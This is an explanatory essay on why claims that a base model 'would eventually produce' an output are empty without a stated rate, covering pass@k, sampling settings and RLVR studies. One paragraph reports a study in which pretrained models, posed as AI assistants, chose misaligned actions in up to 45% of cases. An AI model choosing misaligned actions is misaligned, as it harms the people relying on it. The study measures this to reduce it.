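# Why "a base model would eventually produce it" can be trivially true

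## What is being claimed, and how it is measured

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which uses examples or rewards to turn the model into an assistant or a reasoning model. When the finished model does something notable, people disagree about where the ability came from. One common answer is that it came from the earlier stage, because the base model would eventually have produced the same thing if someone had sampled from it for long enough.

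Suppose a reasoning model solves a hard competition problem. Someone then draws 1,000 answers to the same problem from the base model, finds one correct solution, and concludes that the later training added nothing. The correct solution is a real finding, but it is not enough to support that conclusion, because the base model also failed 999 times.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this argument. It compared reasoning models with their base models and concluded that the base models already had the reasoning before the extra training.

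### How a model is trained and sampled

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Pretraining adjusts these probabilities to fit a very large body of text. To generate an answer, a program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

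P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Two settings change how tokens are sampled. Temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. Values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold and discards the rest.

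The answers a base model "can produce" depend on the sampling method as well as on the model. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. Top-p sampling at 0.95 then drops the third token, because the first two already add up to 0.96. Any answer that needs the third token at this point becomes impossible, although the model gave that token a probability of 0.1. Yue and colleagues used this temperature and top-p, which are ordinary settings.

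Much of the dispute concerns one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each problem, the model generates a group of outputs, or rollouts. An automatic check gives a rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded outputs more probable. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, a rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every rollout in the group fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, a group of eight rollouts will include a correct one only about 4% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason why standard RLVR may be limited to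 problems that the starting model could already sometimes solve.

The origin of a behavior also matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because it changes what post-training has to do. If a base model in the role of an assistant already behaves well most of the time, post-training has to select that behavior and keep it stable. If the good behavior is missing, post-training has to create it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, showed that pretraining data can change this starting point. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI, then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action as an AI assistant. The model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Random choice would give 50%, so this result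 doesn't indicate a settled bad character. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 1% of the training data, reduced the rate to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for good conduct, the rates were 34% for the first model and 9% for the second. These results fit the general account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In that account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

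### Success rate and pass@k

Let p be the success rate: the probability that one sample, under a stated prompt and sampling method, solves the problem or shows the behavior. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the value for a single problem. For a benchmark, researchers average it over all the problems. This average, also known as coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

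*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. With ten samples, the chance of at least one correct solution is nearly 100% for the first problem, 84% for the second and 5% for the third. For the third problem, that chance rises to 39% with 100 samples and 99% with 1,000, without any change to the model.

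The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Codex succeeds on 36% of single samples, averaged over the three problems. Putting 0.36 into the formula with k = 10 gives 99%, but the average of the three pass@10 values is 63%, because the extra tries do little for the hardest problem. A benchmark's pass@10 therefore depends on how the successes are spread over the problems as well as on pass@1, and two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k curves.

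Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to come from samples. Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 2/10 into the first formula, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is right on average, and show that the shortcut comes out consistently too low.

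If no sample is correct, the estimator gives 0 for every k up to n, even if the true p is small but positive. When n equals k, it gives 1 if at least one sample is correct and 0 otherwise. At a true rate of 0.005, a run of 128 samples will include a correct one a little less than half the time, so whether such a problem counts as solvable depends largely on chance.

Pass@k also assumes a perfect judge who can pick the one right answer out of k. A user with 256 candidate proofs and no way to check them gains little from one being correct. The score also depends on the sampling settings. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a large batch benefits from variety.

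### The comparison by Yue and colleagues

Pass@k began as a way to score programs. Yue and colleagues used it to look for the limit of what a model can solve, reasoning that an average over a few tries hides the problems a model solves only rarely. If RLVR teaches new reasoning, the trained model should still solve more problems than the base model when both get many tries.

The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that another group had trained with GRPO, starting directly from the base model. They also included two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to the 30 contest problems of AIME 2024. Other experiments tested programming and visual reasoning, where some of the starting checkpoints had already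 been post-trained. In each mathematics comparison, both models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Each model generated 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest.

At k = 1, the trained models clearly outscored the base models, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

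Yue and colleagues also ran the training themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, and measured coverage during training. The figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
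| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The gain at k = 1 is large, and the loss at k = 256 is modest but steady. The loss is less universal than the paper's summary suggests. Of six RLVR algorithms tested in the same set-up, one (Reinforce++) ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 on both the training and the test problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six ended slightly above it, but the base model already scored 96.2%, which left little room for improvement. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raise this problem more generally in *MATH-Beyond*. Existing base models solve nearly all of MATH500 and AIME 2024 with 1,024 draws, so these tests can hardly show that a trained model has gained a new ability.

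The curves can cross simply because training improves performance on some problems and worsens it on others. For example, a base model might solve one of a benchmark's two problems with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0. The trained model then scores higher at k = 1, by 45% to 16%, and stays ahead up to k = 6. The base model leads from k = 7, and at k = 100 it scores 93% to the trained model's 50%.

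*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies shared across problems, and training as moving probability toward the strategies that score well on average. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problem, the pass@k curves must cross. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve the success rate on all of them at once, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a crossing.

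The curves alone show only that the base model solves more problems at large k. Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model. One piece of evidence is a list of the AIME 2024 problems that each 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, including all 19 that the trained model solved. A similar list of programming problems has one exception, a problem that only the trained model solved.

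They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same low perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. This is weaker evidence than the lists because it covers only two problems, and because an average over a long answer full of routine algebra can hide the one step that the base model would almost never take.

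The method can also give the opposite result. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained by distillation, which uses reasoning written out by a stronger model, and its curve lay above the base model's at every k. They took this as a sign that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns.

How strongly a failure suggests that a model can't solve a problem depends on how many samples were drawn. AceReason-Nemotron's developers had reported that with 64 samples, their RLVR model solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting checkpoint did not. According to the project page of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, further sampling from that checkpoint produced correct answers to all four, three within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120.

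The wording of the claim has varied too. The Decoder, a news site, quoted Yue as saying of RLVR that "it doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve". It also reported that the researcher Nathan Lambert thought the training sets were too narrow to show the fundamental limits of reinforcement learning. The team says on its project page that it does not claim to have proved that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model. In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues said that current RLVR gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary", which is much easier to defend than saying they never do. They reported the same pattern in a larger model, Magistral-Medium.

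Researchers still disagreed about this in 2026. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some problems the model couldn't solve in 256 samples became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model gains new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to the original reading, and attributes the improvement to a changed output distribution rather than to changes in the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors.

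Yue and colleagues raised two objections to their own measure. The first is that in mathematics a model can reach the right final answer by bad reasoning, which becomes more likely as k grows. To address this, they also used programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, and checked some of the mathematical solutions by hand. The second is that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. They replied that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 samples, which anyone with ordinary computing resources can draw.

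## Why the claim is empty without a rate

The objection about an astronomically large k follows from how language models turn scores into probabilities. It therefore applies to nearly every language model and to every kind of output, not just mathematics problems.

### The limit argument

At each step, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

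P(token i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets a positive probability, however badly it fits the text so far. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 3 and −20, the probabilities would be about 0.88, 0.12 and 10^-11.

The probability of a finite string is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive if they all are. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a paper on how a word's predictability relates to the effort of reading it, gives a lower limit. If every token's probability is always at least some number m above zero, a string of n tokens has a probability of at least m^(n+1), with the extra factor for the token that ends the text. Such an m exists for softmax models whose parameters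 stay within fixed bounds.

If at least one string would count as an instance of a behavior, the success rate p is at least as large as that string's probability, so p is positive too. Since 1 − p is below 1, the chance of k failures in a row, (1 − p)^k, shrinks toward 0 as k grows, and pass@k rises toward 1. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole benchmarks. As k goes to infinity, coverage approaches the share of problems with a success rate above zero, which is 100% if the rate is above zero on every problem.

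In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of models. They acknowledge near the start that a model "will achieve perfect coverage" if it gives every sequence a positive probability and the number of samples is unlimited. They add that repeated sampling is practical only if coverage improves within a feasible budget.

The paper's title alludes to the infinite monkey theorem. A monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever will type any given text, such as *Hamlet*, with probability 1. In 1913, the mathematician Émile Borel wrote that a million monkeys typing ten hours a day were extremely unlikely to reproduce the books of the world's richest libraries, and that a violation of the laws of statistical mechanics was even less likely.

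For language models, the counterpart of the monkey is a program that picks every token uniformly at random. Each token has probability 1/V, so every string has a positive probability, and the program's coverage also tends to 100%.

### A claim that holds for every model

The sentence "the base model would eventually produce it" is therefore true of any base model, including GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is very weak by current standards. It is also true of the random program, so it can't explain why one model has an ability and another lacks it.

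Brown and colleagues found that on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code. People hope to learn about such differences in pretraining from a base model's outputs, but the claim that a model would eventually solve a problem doesn't distinguish Gemma from Pythia, because it is true of both for every problem.

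No finite number of failed samples can refute the claim either, because there is always a positive success rate low enough to make that many failures unsurprising. After 10,000 failures, a defender can suggest that the rate is one in a million, in which case 10,000 failures in a row would happen 99% of the time. After ten million failures, the defender can suggest one in a billion, and a run of that length is again 99% likely.

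The claim also doesn't distinguish a base model from its post-trained version, because both use softmax. If neither model has a success rate of exactly zero on any problem, both pass@k curves approach 100% as k grows. The lead that Yue and colleagues found for base models at large k is real, but it must then disappear at even larger k, so it holds only for a particular range of sampling budgets.

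*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the claim can conceal when it gives no rate. The paper compares ProRL-1.5B, which had unusually long RLVR training, with its starting checkpoint, which was already a reasoning model made by distillation. One test used dice problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The figures measure coverage.

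| Samples per problem | Starting checkpoint | ProRL-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 8 | 2% | 92% |
| 32 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

With 32 samples, the trained model solved all of these problems and the starting checkpoint solved one in ten. The last row alone would suggest that the training had no effect on them. A large gain is unsurprising here because ProRL's training data included Reasoning Gym puzzles. The gain is in the rate, so a statement about what each model would eventually do leaves it out.

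### Rare outputs that are far above chance

For random typing, the wait for a given text is beyond any physical scale. Take one fixed string of 100 tokens, about a paragraph of English, and a program that draws each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000, which is close to the size of Qwen2.5's. The chance that a single attempt matches the string is

(1/150,000)^100 ≈ 2.5 × 10^-518

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 protons. If each one generated a trillion such strings every second for 30 billion years, there would be about 10^110 attempts. The chance that at least one matched would be around 10^-408.

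Now suppose that a base model writes the same string once in a million samples. Someone who draws 1,000 samples will probably never see it, but a rate of 10^-6 is still about 4 × 10^511 times the rate of the random program, so something in the model must strongly favor this string. A claim about an output isn't trivial just because the output is rare. The claim's significance depends on how far the rate lies above chance, and nobody can judge that if the claim omits the rate.

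A model can store, or memorize, training text that it has almost no chance of generating. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calculates that a model would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of generating a string that just reaches one of the paper's memorization thresholds, a rate of about 10^-21 per attempt. In practice, nobody will ever sample that string, but it still counts as memorized under the paper's matched-comparison test. The paper calls a text "extractably memorized" only if the model can also generate it within a realistic number of queries. With a budget of 100,000 samples, much less text is extractable than the matched comparison identifies as memorized.

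*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes how to calculate rates this small. A program feeds the known text into the model, reads off the probability of each actual next token, and adds the logarithms. A single pass gives the probability of the whole text, even when sampling it would take longer than the age of the universe.

The method only works for a fixed target. To find the rate of "some correct proof", one would have to add up the probabilities of all correct proofs, and nobody can list them. The probability of one known proof gives a lower limit on that rate, but usually a useless one, because any particular long text is improbable. If the tokens of a 1,000-token answer have a geometric mean probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^-97. The model would essentially never write that exact answer again, although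 it might solve the same problem in half its attempts. For reasoning tasks, the relevant event is producing any of a large class of answers, and sampling is the practical way to estimate its rate.

### When the probability is exactly zero

The limit argument assumes that a program samples from the full softmax distribution. Many programs exclude low-probability tokens, which makes some strings impossible.

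Top-p truncation often reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p value of 0.95. Under these settings, even a token with a probability of 0.1 can be excluded, and every answer that needs it at that point then has a probability of zero. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, leaves only one possible string.

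Length limits have a similar effect. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per answer in mathematics, and Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768. In Wu and colleagues' study, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint used about 16,400 tokens on average for AIME 2024 problems. The shorter limit would have cut off many of those answers, and the model could not have completed any solution that needed more tokens, at any k.

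Computer arithmetic also turns some very small probabilities into zero. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10^-45, so if a token's logit is more than about 104 below the highest one, its probability rounds to zero. If a program starts its random number generator from a 64-bit seed for each answer and nothing else varies, it can give at most 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, different answers to one prompt. There are about 4 × 10^517 strings of 100 tokens, so almost all of them would never appear, however long the program ran.

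Taken literally, "the base model would eventually produce it" is false for many strings under many settings. The claim therefore has some content, but mostly about the sampling settings rather than the model. Changing top-p from 0.95 to 1 can make an impossible answer possible without changing the model. Sampling can't show that a string's probability is zero, because a very small probability can produce the same unbroken run of failures. For a fixed string, the one-pass calculation can show this, since it reveals whether any token falls outside the top-p set.

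### A theorem about support

Wu and colleagues also argue mathematically that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its starting point. They define a model's support as the set of correct outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Their first theorem is that the trained model's support lies inside the base model's. They reason that RLVR learns from outputs the model itself samples, so an output with zero probability never appears, never earns a reward and stays at zero. A corollary is that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

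A softmax base model's support contains every correct output, so the theorem reduces to the statement that the trained model's correct outputs are correct. This would still be true if the model's weights were random. The corollary is equally empty because both limits are 1.

Truncated sampling sets some probabilities to exactly zero, but the theorem still doesn't hold. Top-p sampling discards tokens based on their current probabilities, which training changes. A neural network's parameters affect many strings at once, so rewarding one answer can raise the probability of a discarded token in another answer until top-p no longer discards it.

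Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact-zero assumption rarely holds, so they count an output as part of a model's "empirical support" only if its probability is above a small positive threshold, ε. This is the right kind of fix because it brings in a rate. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly counts only the successes that a model can reach within a fixed number of rollouts. It reports that RLVR can improve performance on the current goal while making the behaviors needed for later goals too rare to sample and reinforce.

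Wu et al.'s second theorem extends the first to empirical support, but the proof has a gap. An output whose probability is below ε but above zero can become more likely when training pushes down wrong answers. Wu and colleagues show that over K training steps, this multiplies the probability of a T-token output by at most e^(2rTK), where r is the learning rate. They call the resulting probability negligible because any finite multiple of ε vanishes as ε approaches zero. But in an experiment ε is fixed, and the bound on the multiplier can be enormous. With a learning rate of 10^-6, 1,000 steps and 10,000-token answers, it is e^20, or nearly 500 million. The proof also assumes that rewarding sampled answers doesn't affect unsampled ones, which is false for a network with shared parameters.

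Their measurements are more informative than their theorems. Across all the benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting checkpoint missed, and missed 175 that the checkpoint solved. The 48 gains are hard to reconcile with an absolute barrier, but the 175 losses support the more modest claim that this training lost more problems than it gained within a fixed budget.

### What a rated claim has to state

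A claim about a success rate needs to specify the event, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of samples, and the number of hits, with an interval around the estimated rate. Memorization research already uses claims like this. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews a definition under which a text is extractable if a model given its beginning has at least a stated probability of generating the exact continuation within a stated number of independent queries. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses passages of 100 tokens, with the first 50 as the prompt and the last 50 as the target. It specifies sampling at a temperature of 1 from the 40 most likely tokens and names the model each time, so someone with the same model and passage could repeat the measurement.

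The event needs a rule that decides whether any given output counts. For a book passage, the rule could require an exact match or allow a few changed tokens, and the looser rule can raise the rate but not lower it. For mathematics, Wu and colleagues treat all answers that reach the same verified result as one event, whatever the reasoning looks like. The program that checks the answers is also part of the definition. On the Reasoning Gym puzzles, the starting checkpoint often wrote fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language, when the checker required a form such as 3/4. It also put spaces between the letters of palindromes, which the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the answer extraction to accept such answers. They say this is why their results differ from those ProRL's developers reported. Without the changes, formatting would have accounted for some of the apparent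 difference in reasoning.

A claim can also become empty if it leaves the prompt open. A model that can copy text will produce almost any short passage if the prompt contains the passage and asks for a copy. Saying that some prompt would make a base model show a behavior is therefore nearly as weak as saying that the model would eventually show it. Less extreme differences between prompts also matter. Yue and colleagues gave no worked examples in their prompts, and they note that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers without them. Their success rates are for base models prompted this way, and adding a few worked examples could change the rates considerably.

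The sampling settings include temperature, truncation and the length limit. The samples should also be independent draws under the same conditions. If a researcher adjusts the prompt after every failure, the final success results from the last prompt and the researcher's search for it, and the earlier failures are weak evidence of that prompt's success rate.

A rate estimated from only a few hits needs an interval because it is very uncertain. If the base model solves a competition problem once in 1,000 samples, the natural estimate of its rate is 0.1%. A standard exact 95% interval runs from about 1 in 40,000, where the chance of one or more hits is 2.5%, to about 1 in 180, where the chance of one or fewer is 2.5%. The two ends differ by a factor of more than 200. Ten hits in 10,000 samples give the same estimate but a much narrower interval, from about 1 in 2,100 to about 1 in 540.

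The researcher should also fix the number of samples in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the first success will always have a success to report. If they then estimate the rate as one divided by the number of samples drawn, the estimate will be too high on average, because early successes produce very large estimates. With a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate would be about 0.7%. Claims about what a model "eventually" produced are especially prone to this error, since the search may have ended because the model had just succeeded.

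### Converting between rates and numbers of samples

A stated rate tells a researcher how many samples to draw. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the number of samples n must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the required number of samples is about 3/p.

| Success rate per sample | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
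|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 10^-21 (the memorization example) | about 3 × 10^21 |
| 2.5 × 10^-518 (random typing of 100 tokens) | about 1.2 × 10^518 |

If each sample has a small probability p of being a hit, a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit takes about 3/p samples. The average wait for the first hit is only 1/p samples, but a researcher who stops there will have seen no hit about 37% of the time.

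The same equation gives an upper limit on the rate p when every sample fails, which Wu and colleagues derive in an appendix. If p were above about 3/k, k samples would produce at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so zero hits in k samples suggest that p is at most about 3/k. For the 8,192 samples they used in most of their mathematics comparisons, the limit is 3.66 × 10^-4, or about 1 in 2,700. They use this limit to help choose ε.

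By the same rule, zero hits in 128 samples, the number Yue and colleagues drew on most benchmarks, are consistent with any rate up to about 2.3%. With 64 samples, the bound is about 4.6%. AceReason-Nemotron's starting checkpoint failed to solve four AIME problems in 64 samples. Those failures were weak evidence of a new ability, so it isn't surprising that more sampling turned up correct answers. The Pythia models' 10,000 failures on each CodeContests problem are much stronger evidence, since they limit the rate on any one problem to about 3 in 10,000.

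Failures on several problems can also be combined, but only to bound the average success rate. If a model fails all k samples on each of N problems, that average is at most about 3/(Nk), again at 95% confidence. For 100 problems with 10,000 samples each, the bound is 3 in a million. A single problem could still have a rate well above the average.

The confidence level also needs care when a benchmark contains many problems. If a model had a success rate of 3.66 × 10^-4 on each of 500 problems, about 25 of them would still show no successes after 8,192 samples per problem. Every problem listed as "unsolvable" after such a run would be one the model can solve at the same rate as the others.

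The bound doesn't show how far below it the true rate lies. If the random program failed to type the 100-token string in 8,192 attempts, the bound would again be 3.66 × 10^-4, more than 500 orders of magnitude above the true rate. A base model that writes the string once in 10,000 samples on average would also miss it in 8,192 attempts about 44% of the time.

The original claim can be false once it includes a rate. If someone says that a base model solves a problem at least once in 1,000 samples under stated conditions, 3,000 failures in a row are strong evidence against it. Equally strong evidence against a rate of one in a million requires about three million failures in a row, which is possible but takes a lot of compute for long answers. A rate of 10^-21 is too low to test by sampling, so the evidence has to come from calculating the model's probability of producing a fixed text.

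## Comparing the result with guessing

Once a claim states a rate and a number of samples, the next step is to work out how well guessing would do in the same number of tries. Typing at random is a very weak way to guess, because it has to produce a whole solution one token at a time. Guessing is far easier on many mathematics benchmarks, where the checker tests only the final answer and a guesser only has to hit the right number.

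The guessing baseline is the coverage a method reaches in the same number of tries without using the question. If a model's coverage is no higher than this baseline, it gives no evidence that the model can solve the problems. The model may still be able to solve them, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as its success rate on single samples.

### Why few possible answers make coverage cheap

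Suppose a problem has A possible answers, only one of them correct, and a program picks an answer uniformly at random on each try. Each try succeeds with probability 1/A, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/A)^k, which exceeds 95% after about 3A tries. The table gives the result for three sizes of answer set.

| Tries | 4 possible answers | 30 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
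| 10 | 94% | 29% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 100% | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 64.1% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% | 99.97% |

The last column applies to AIME, the contest used in most of the RLVR studies. Every AIME answer is an integer between 0 and 999, according to the benchmark description in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). A single random guess therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 8,192 random guesses at the same problem will almost always include the correct answer.

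Whether a benchmark is vulnerable to guessing therefore depends on the sampling budget. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates a benchmark's guessability as at least "moderate" if uninformed guessing would pass 10% of the tasks. On AIME, guessing random integers reaches that level after 106 tries per problem.

Some papers leave out the questions that are easiest to guess. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a self-training method, excludes multiple-choice tests from its pass@k curves because a model can raise its score there by sampling many guesses. The curves still include AIME at up to 128 samples, where random integers would score 12%. A free-form question can also have very few plausible answers. *Hinted Scaling Laws* kept only the free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, then removed another 14 by hand that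 were yes/no questions, listed the options in the text or asked how many of several statements were true.

Dragoi and colleagues give an example from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems. In one of its probability tasks, the test set has only 30 different correct answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, the starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem. A program with a list of the 30 answers could do the same in at most 30 tries per problem. The model had a harder task because it didn't have the list, but it also had about 270 times as many tries. Dragoi and colleagues conclude that coverage with so many samples mixes ability with chance, and they propose counting only problems that a model solves in at least a stated share of its samples.

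### What random integers would score on AIME

Wu and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per AIME problem from a starting checkpoint with 7 billion parameters. The checkpoint solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024 and all 30 from 2025. They don't compare these scores with guessing, but the formula above gives the comparison. A program that printed 8,192 random integers from 0 to 999 for each problem would solve 29.99 of 30 problems on average, and all 30 about 99% of the time.

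Scores at this budget can't distinguish one model from another. AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, two RLVR models trained from the same checkpoint, also solved 28 and 30 problems, respectively. But single-sample accuracy, averaged over 32 answers per AIME 2024 problem, was 53% for the starting checkpoint, 66% for AceReason and 67% for Skywork. Guessing integers at random would be right 0.1% of the time, so the checkpoint was certainly not guessing on the test as a whole.

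However, an average can hide how a model does on the hardest problems. Random integers would match the right answer about eight times in 8,192 tries, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model does better than guessing. At least 14 of the 8,192 answers would have to be correct to show, at the usual 5% level, that a model beats random integers on a given problem. With only 128 samples, two correct answers are enough, because the chance of random integers matching two or more times is below 1%.

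The number of correct answers on each problem is therefore more informative than whether any were correct. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two AIME 2024 problems, each of which a 1.5-billion-parameter starting checkpoint solved in 14 of 128 samples. For either problem, the chance that random integer guesses would do as well is about 10^-24.

A model can also be much better than guessing on single samples and worse than guessing at large k. The 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint answered 31% of single samples correctly on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, it solved 24 of the 30 problems with 8,192 samples, a score that random integers would reach after about 1,600 tries. The model needs more tries because it repeats answers. Giving the same wrong answer 5,000 times rules out only one integer, while the random program keeps trying new ones. Yang found an extreme case of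 this after RLVR. On 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting checkpoint had solved, the trained model's successes fell to zero because it settled on one wrong answer. The length limit didn't cause these failures, since more than 99% of the model's attempts on those problems ended normally with a final answer.

The same calculation applies to the comparison by Yue and colleagues. With 1,024 tries per problem, guessing random integers would solve 19.2 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on average, and 23 or more about one time in ten. The 7-billion-parameter trained model solved 19, and its base model solved 23. Success within 1,024 samples therefore shows that a base model does better than random tokens, but on AIME it doesn't show that the model does better than random final answers. Guessing is much less likely to explain the programming results.

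The lists of solved problems are more informative than the totals, because the trained model's 19 were all among the base model's 23. If someone picked 19 problems and 23 problems independently at random from the 30, all 19 would be among the 23 about once in 6,000 attempts, so the two models can't both have been printing uniformly random integers. They could still have shared a preference for certain answers, such as small integers, which would lead both to "solve" the problems with those answers.

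For very weak models, even the total number of problems solved can match guessing. Wu and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from a one-billion-parameter starting checkpoint of OLMo 2. It solved 6 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 7 of the 30 from 2025. The same number of random integer guesses would solve an average of 6.8 problems in each set. These scores are therefore no evidence that the model can solve AIME problems, although it did solve 78% of the easier problems in MATH500.

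### Listing the most common answers

Some answers to real test questions are more common than others, and a guesser who knows the common ones has an advantage. MATH is a set of competition problems with a training part and a test part. The most common answer in the training part is 2, followed by 1, 3, 6 and 5.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a baseline called TrainCounts. For every test problem, TrainCounts guesses the most common training answer first, then the second most common, and so on, without using the problem's text. Its coverage at k is the share of test problems whose right answer is among the k most common training answers. Yona and colleagues compared it with model answers that Brown and colleagues had collected for 128 MATH test problems, using 1,000 samples per problem. With 1,000 guesses per problem, TrainCounts included the right answer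 for 73% of the problems.

To show how much a model adds, they rescale its coverage:

normalized coverage = (model coverage − baseline coverage) / (1 − baseline coverage)

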